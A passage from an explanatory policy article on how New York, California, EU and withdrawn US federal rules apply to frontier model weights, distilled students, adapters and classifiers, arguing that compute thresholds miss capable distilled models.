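In March 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that removed the distillation clause from the state's frontier AI law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the new definition is nearly word for word California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now counts both the original training and later modifications towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* shows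 that the definition was unchanged in November. A student model that starts from random weights and takes little compute to train will therefore be outside the law when it takes effect in January.

The rewrite also weakened the requirement to report stolen weights. The early version required developers to report a theft if it was evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. New York now uses California's narrower definition of an incident, though developers have to report within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

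### The withdrawn export rule

For a few months in 2025, the US federal government also planned to control model weights. In January the Commerce Department published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to the export control list. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for many recipients based in allied countries.

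Published weights were exempt, as were private fine-tunes of published models unless the extra training was extensive. A fine-tuned version of a closed model would presumably have stayed controlled if the original was, because its weights still reflected the original training. A small student model would have fallen below the threshold, as it does in California.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, and promised a replacement. Neither a new control on weights nor a federal law on distillation appears to have followed by December 2026, despite the distillation campaigns that American companies have reported. Cooley wrote in March that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so without passing rules of its own, the duties to describe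 weight security under California and New York law could also disappear.

### The six files under the live texts

The table assumes that the developer earns more than $500 million a year, has signed the EU Code, and sells the parent model in all three places. It also assumes that no public model is as good as the parent, and that the student and the classifier started from random weights. For a model marked "covered", the EU requires the developer to provide adequate security, while the two states require it only to describe its own practices and follow them.

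| File | Covered | Not covered | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit serving build | EU, California, New York | | |
| Small distilled model | | California, New York | EU |
| Reduced-refusal version | EU, California, New York | | |
| Customer fine-tune | EU, California, New York, while the developer holds the file | | All three, if the insurer holds a copy |
| Adapter alone | | | EU, California, New York |
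| Small misuse classifier | | EU, California, New York | |

An adapter's status is unclear under all of these definitions because they describe a whole model. California and New York define a model weight as a number "in a frontier model" that training adjusts. An adapter's numbers fit that definition while a server runs them with the base model, but perhaps not while they are stored separately. In the EU, a provider that makes an adapter for its own model is still developing the same model, but it is uncertain whether the adapter alone counts as the model's weights.

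The classifier is outside all three because it does one narrow job. The Commission's guidelines exclude narrow models, such as one that only transcribes speech, even if training them took a lot of compute. California and New York similarly require a frontier model to be designed for general output. These rules work well for a small classifier, but they could also exclude one that a developer made by fine-tuning the trillion-parameter parent. The developer could argue that it designed the fine-tuned model only to output "allow" or "block".

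None of these provisions clearly protects the parent model's stored answers, because the answers are text, not weights. The provisions also don't cover the insurer's letters, which fall under privacy law.

### Why compute thresholds miss capable students

Compute thresholds suit large original models. The rule is simple to apply, and a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. For models trained from scratch on ordinary text, compute is also a reasonable guide to ability, because it rises with both model size and the amount of data.

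Distillation weakens this link because the student benefits from training that the law counts only toward its teacher. The student in the example took about 28 times less compute than its teacher. DeepSeek's students came close to their teacher despite being much smaller. A cost threshold has the same flaw, since it counts what the developer spent on the student but not what it had already spent on the teacher.

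California's legislators knew their definition might be too narrow. One of SB 53's findings is that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider how early and easily a developer can tell whether the law applies, and whether outsiders can check. Those criteria favour defining models by compute, so the first review may well leave the gap open.

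Adding the teacher's compute to every student's total would cover too many models. A small misuse classifier distilled from a frontier model would exceed the compute threshold, and so might a model trained on web pages that include text from a frontier model. A better rule would presume that a student of a covered model is also covered, and let the developer rebut this with tests of each dangerous ability. The EU already lets providers contest the presumption that applies above 10²⁵ training operations, so the procedure would be familiar. The rule would work mainly for students that a developer distils from its own models, because a rival that distils a model in secret will not disclose the teacher.

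The EU may soon reconsider its compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter expected its rules to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to consider raising it or using measures of capability. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. A higher threshold would relieve companies whose models are no longer near the frontier, but it would also exclude more distilled models unless the Commission added a capability test.
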